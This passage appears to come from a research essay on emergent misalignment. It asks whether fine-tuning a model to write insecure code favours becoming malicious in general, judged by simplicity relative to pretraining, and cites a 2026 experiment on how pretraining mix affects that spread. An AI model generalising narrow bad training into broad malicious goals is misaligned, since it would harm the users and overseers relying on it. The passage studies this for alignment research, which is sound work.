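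It's hard to say which rule is simpler by absolute program length. Relative to a pretrained model, the broad rule could easily be simpler. The pretraining data includes many malicious characters, so the model may need only a small change to become one, while to be malicious only in code, it would also have to learn a boundary. This would fit Ebtekar and colleagues' relative measure of simplicity. It would also mean that the goals that are easy to reach depend mostly on the pretraining data, and maximizing hydrogen is unlikely to be among them.

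*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) provides some evidence that pretraining matters in this way. The experiment used artificial tasks with more than one variant, one of which counted as misaligned. The researchers pretrained models on different proportions of the misaligned variant, from 32.5% to 100%. They then fine-tuned the models on that variant of a single task for only eight steps and measured how far the change spread to other tasks. For an easy task, the pretraining mix made little difference. For a hard task, the ratio of the change on other tasks to the change on the fine-tuned task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the proportion increased. The researchers suggest that when a task is hard to learn, the broader change relies on representations learned in pretraining.

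That result concerns what the model had already learned, and the experiment didn't use weight norm, flatness or description length to predict it. To apply weight norm here, we would compare the smallest change to the pretrained weights that only makes the model write insecure code with the smallest change that makes it malicious in general. If the second change is smaller, a preference for small changes would favour the broader goal.
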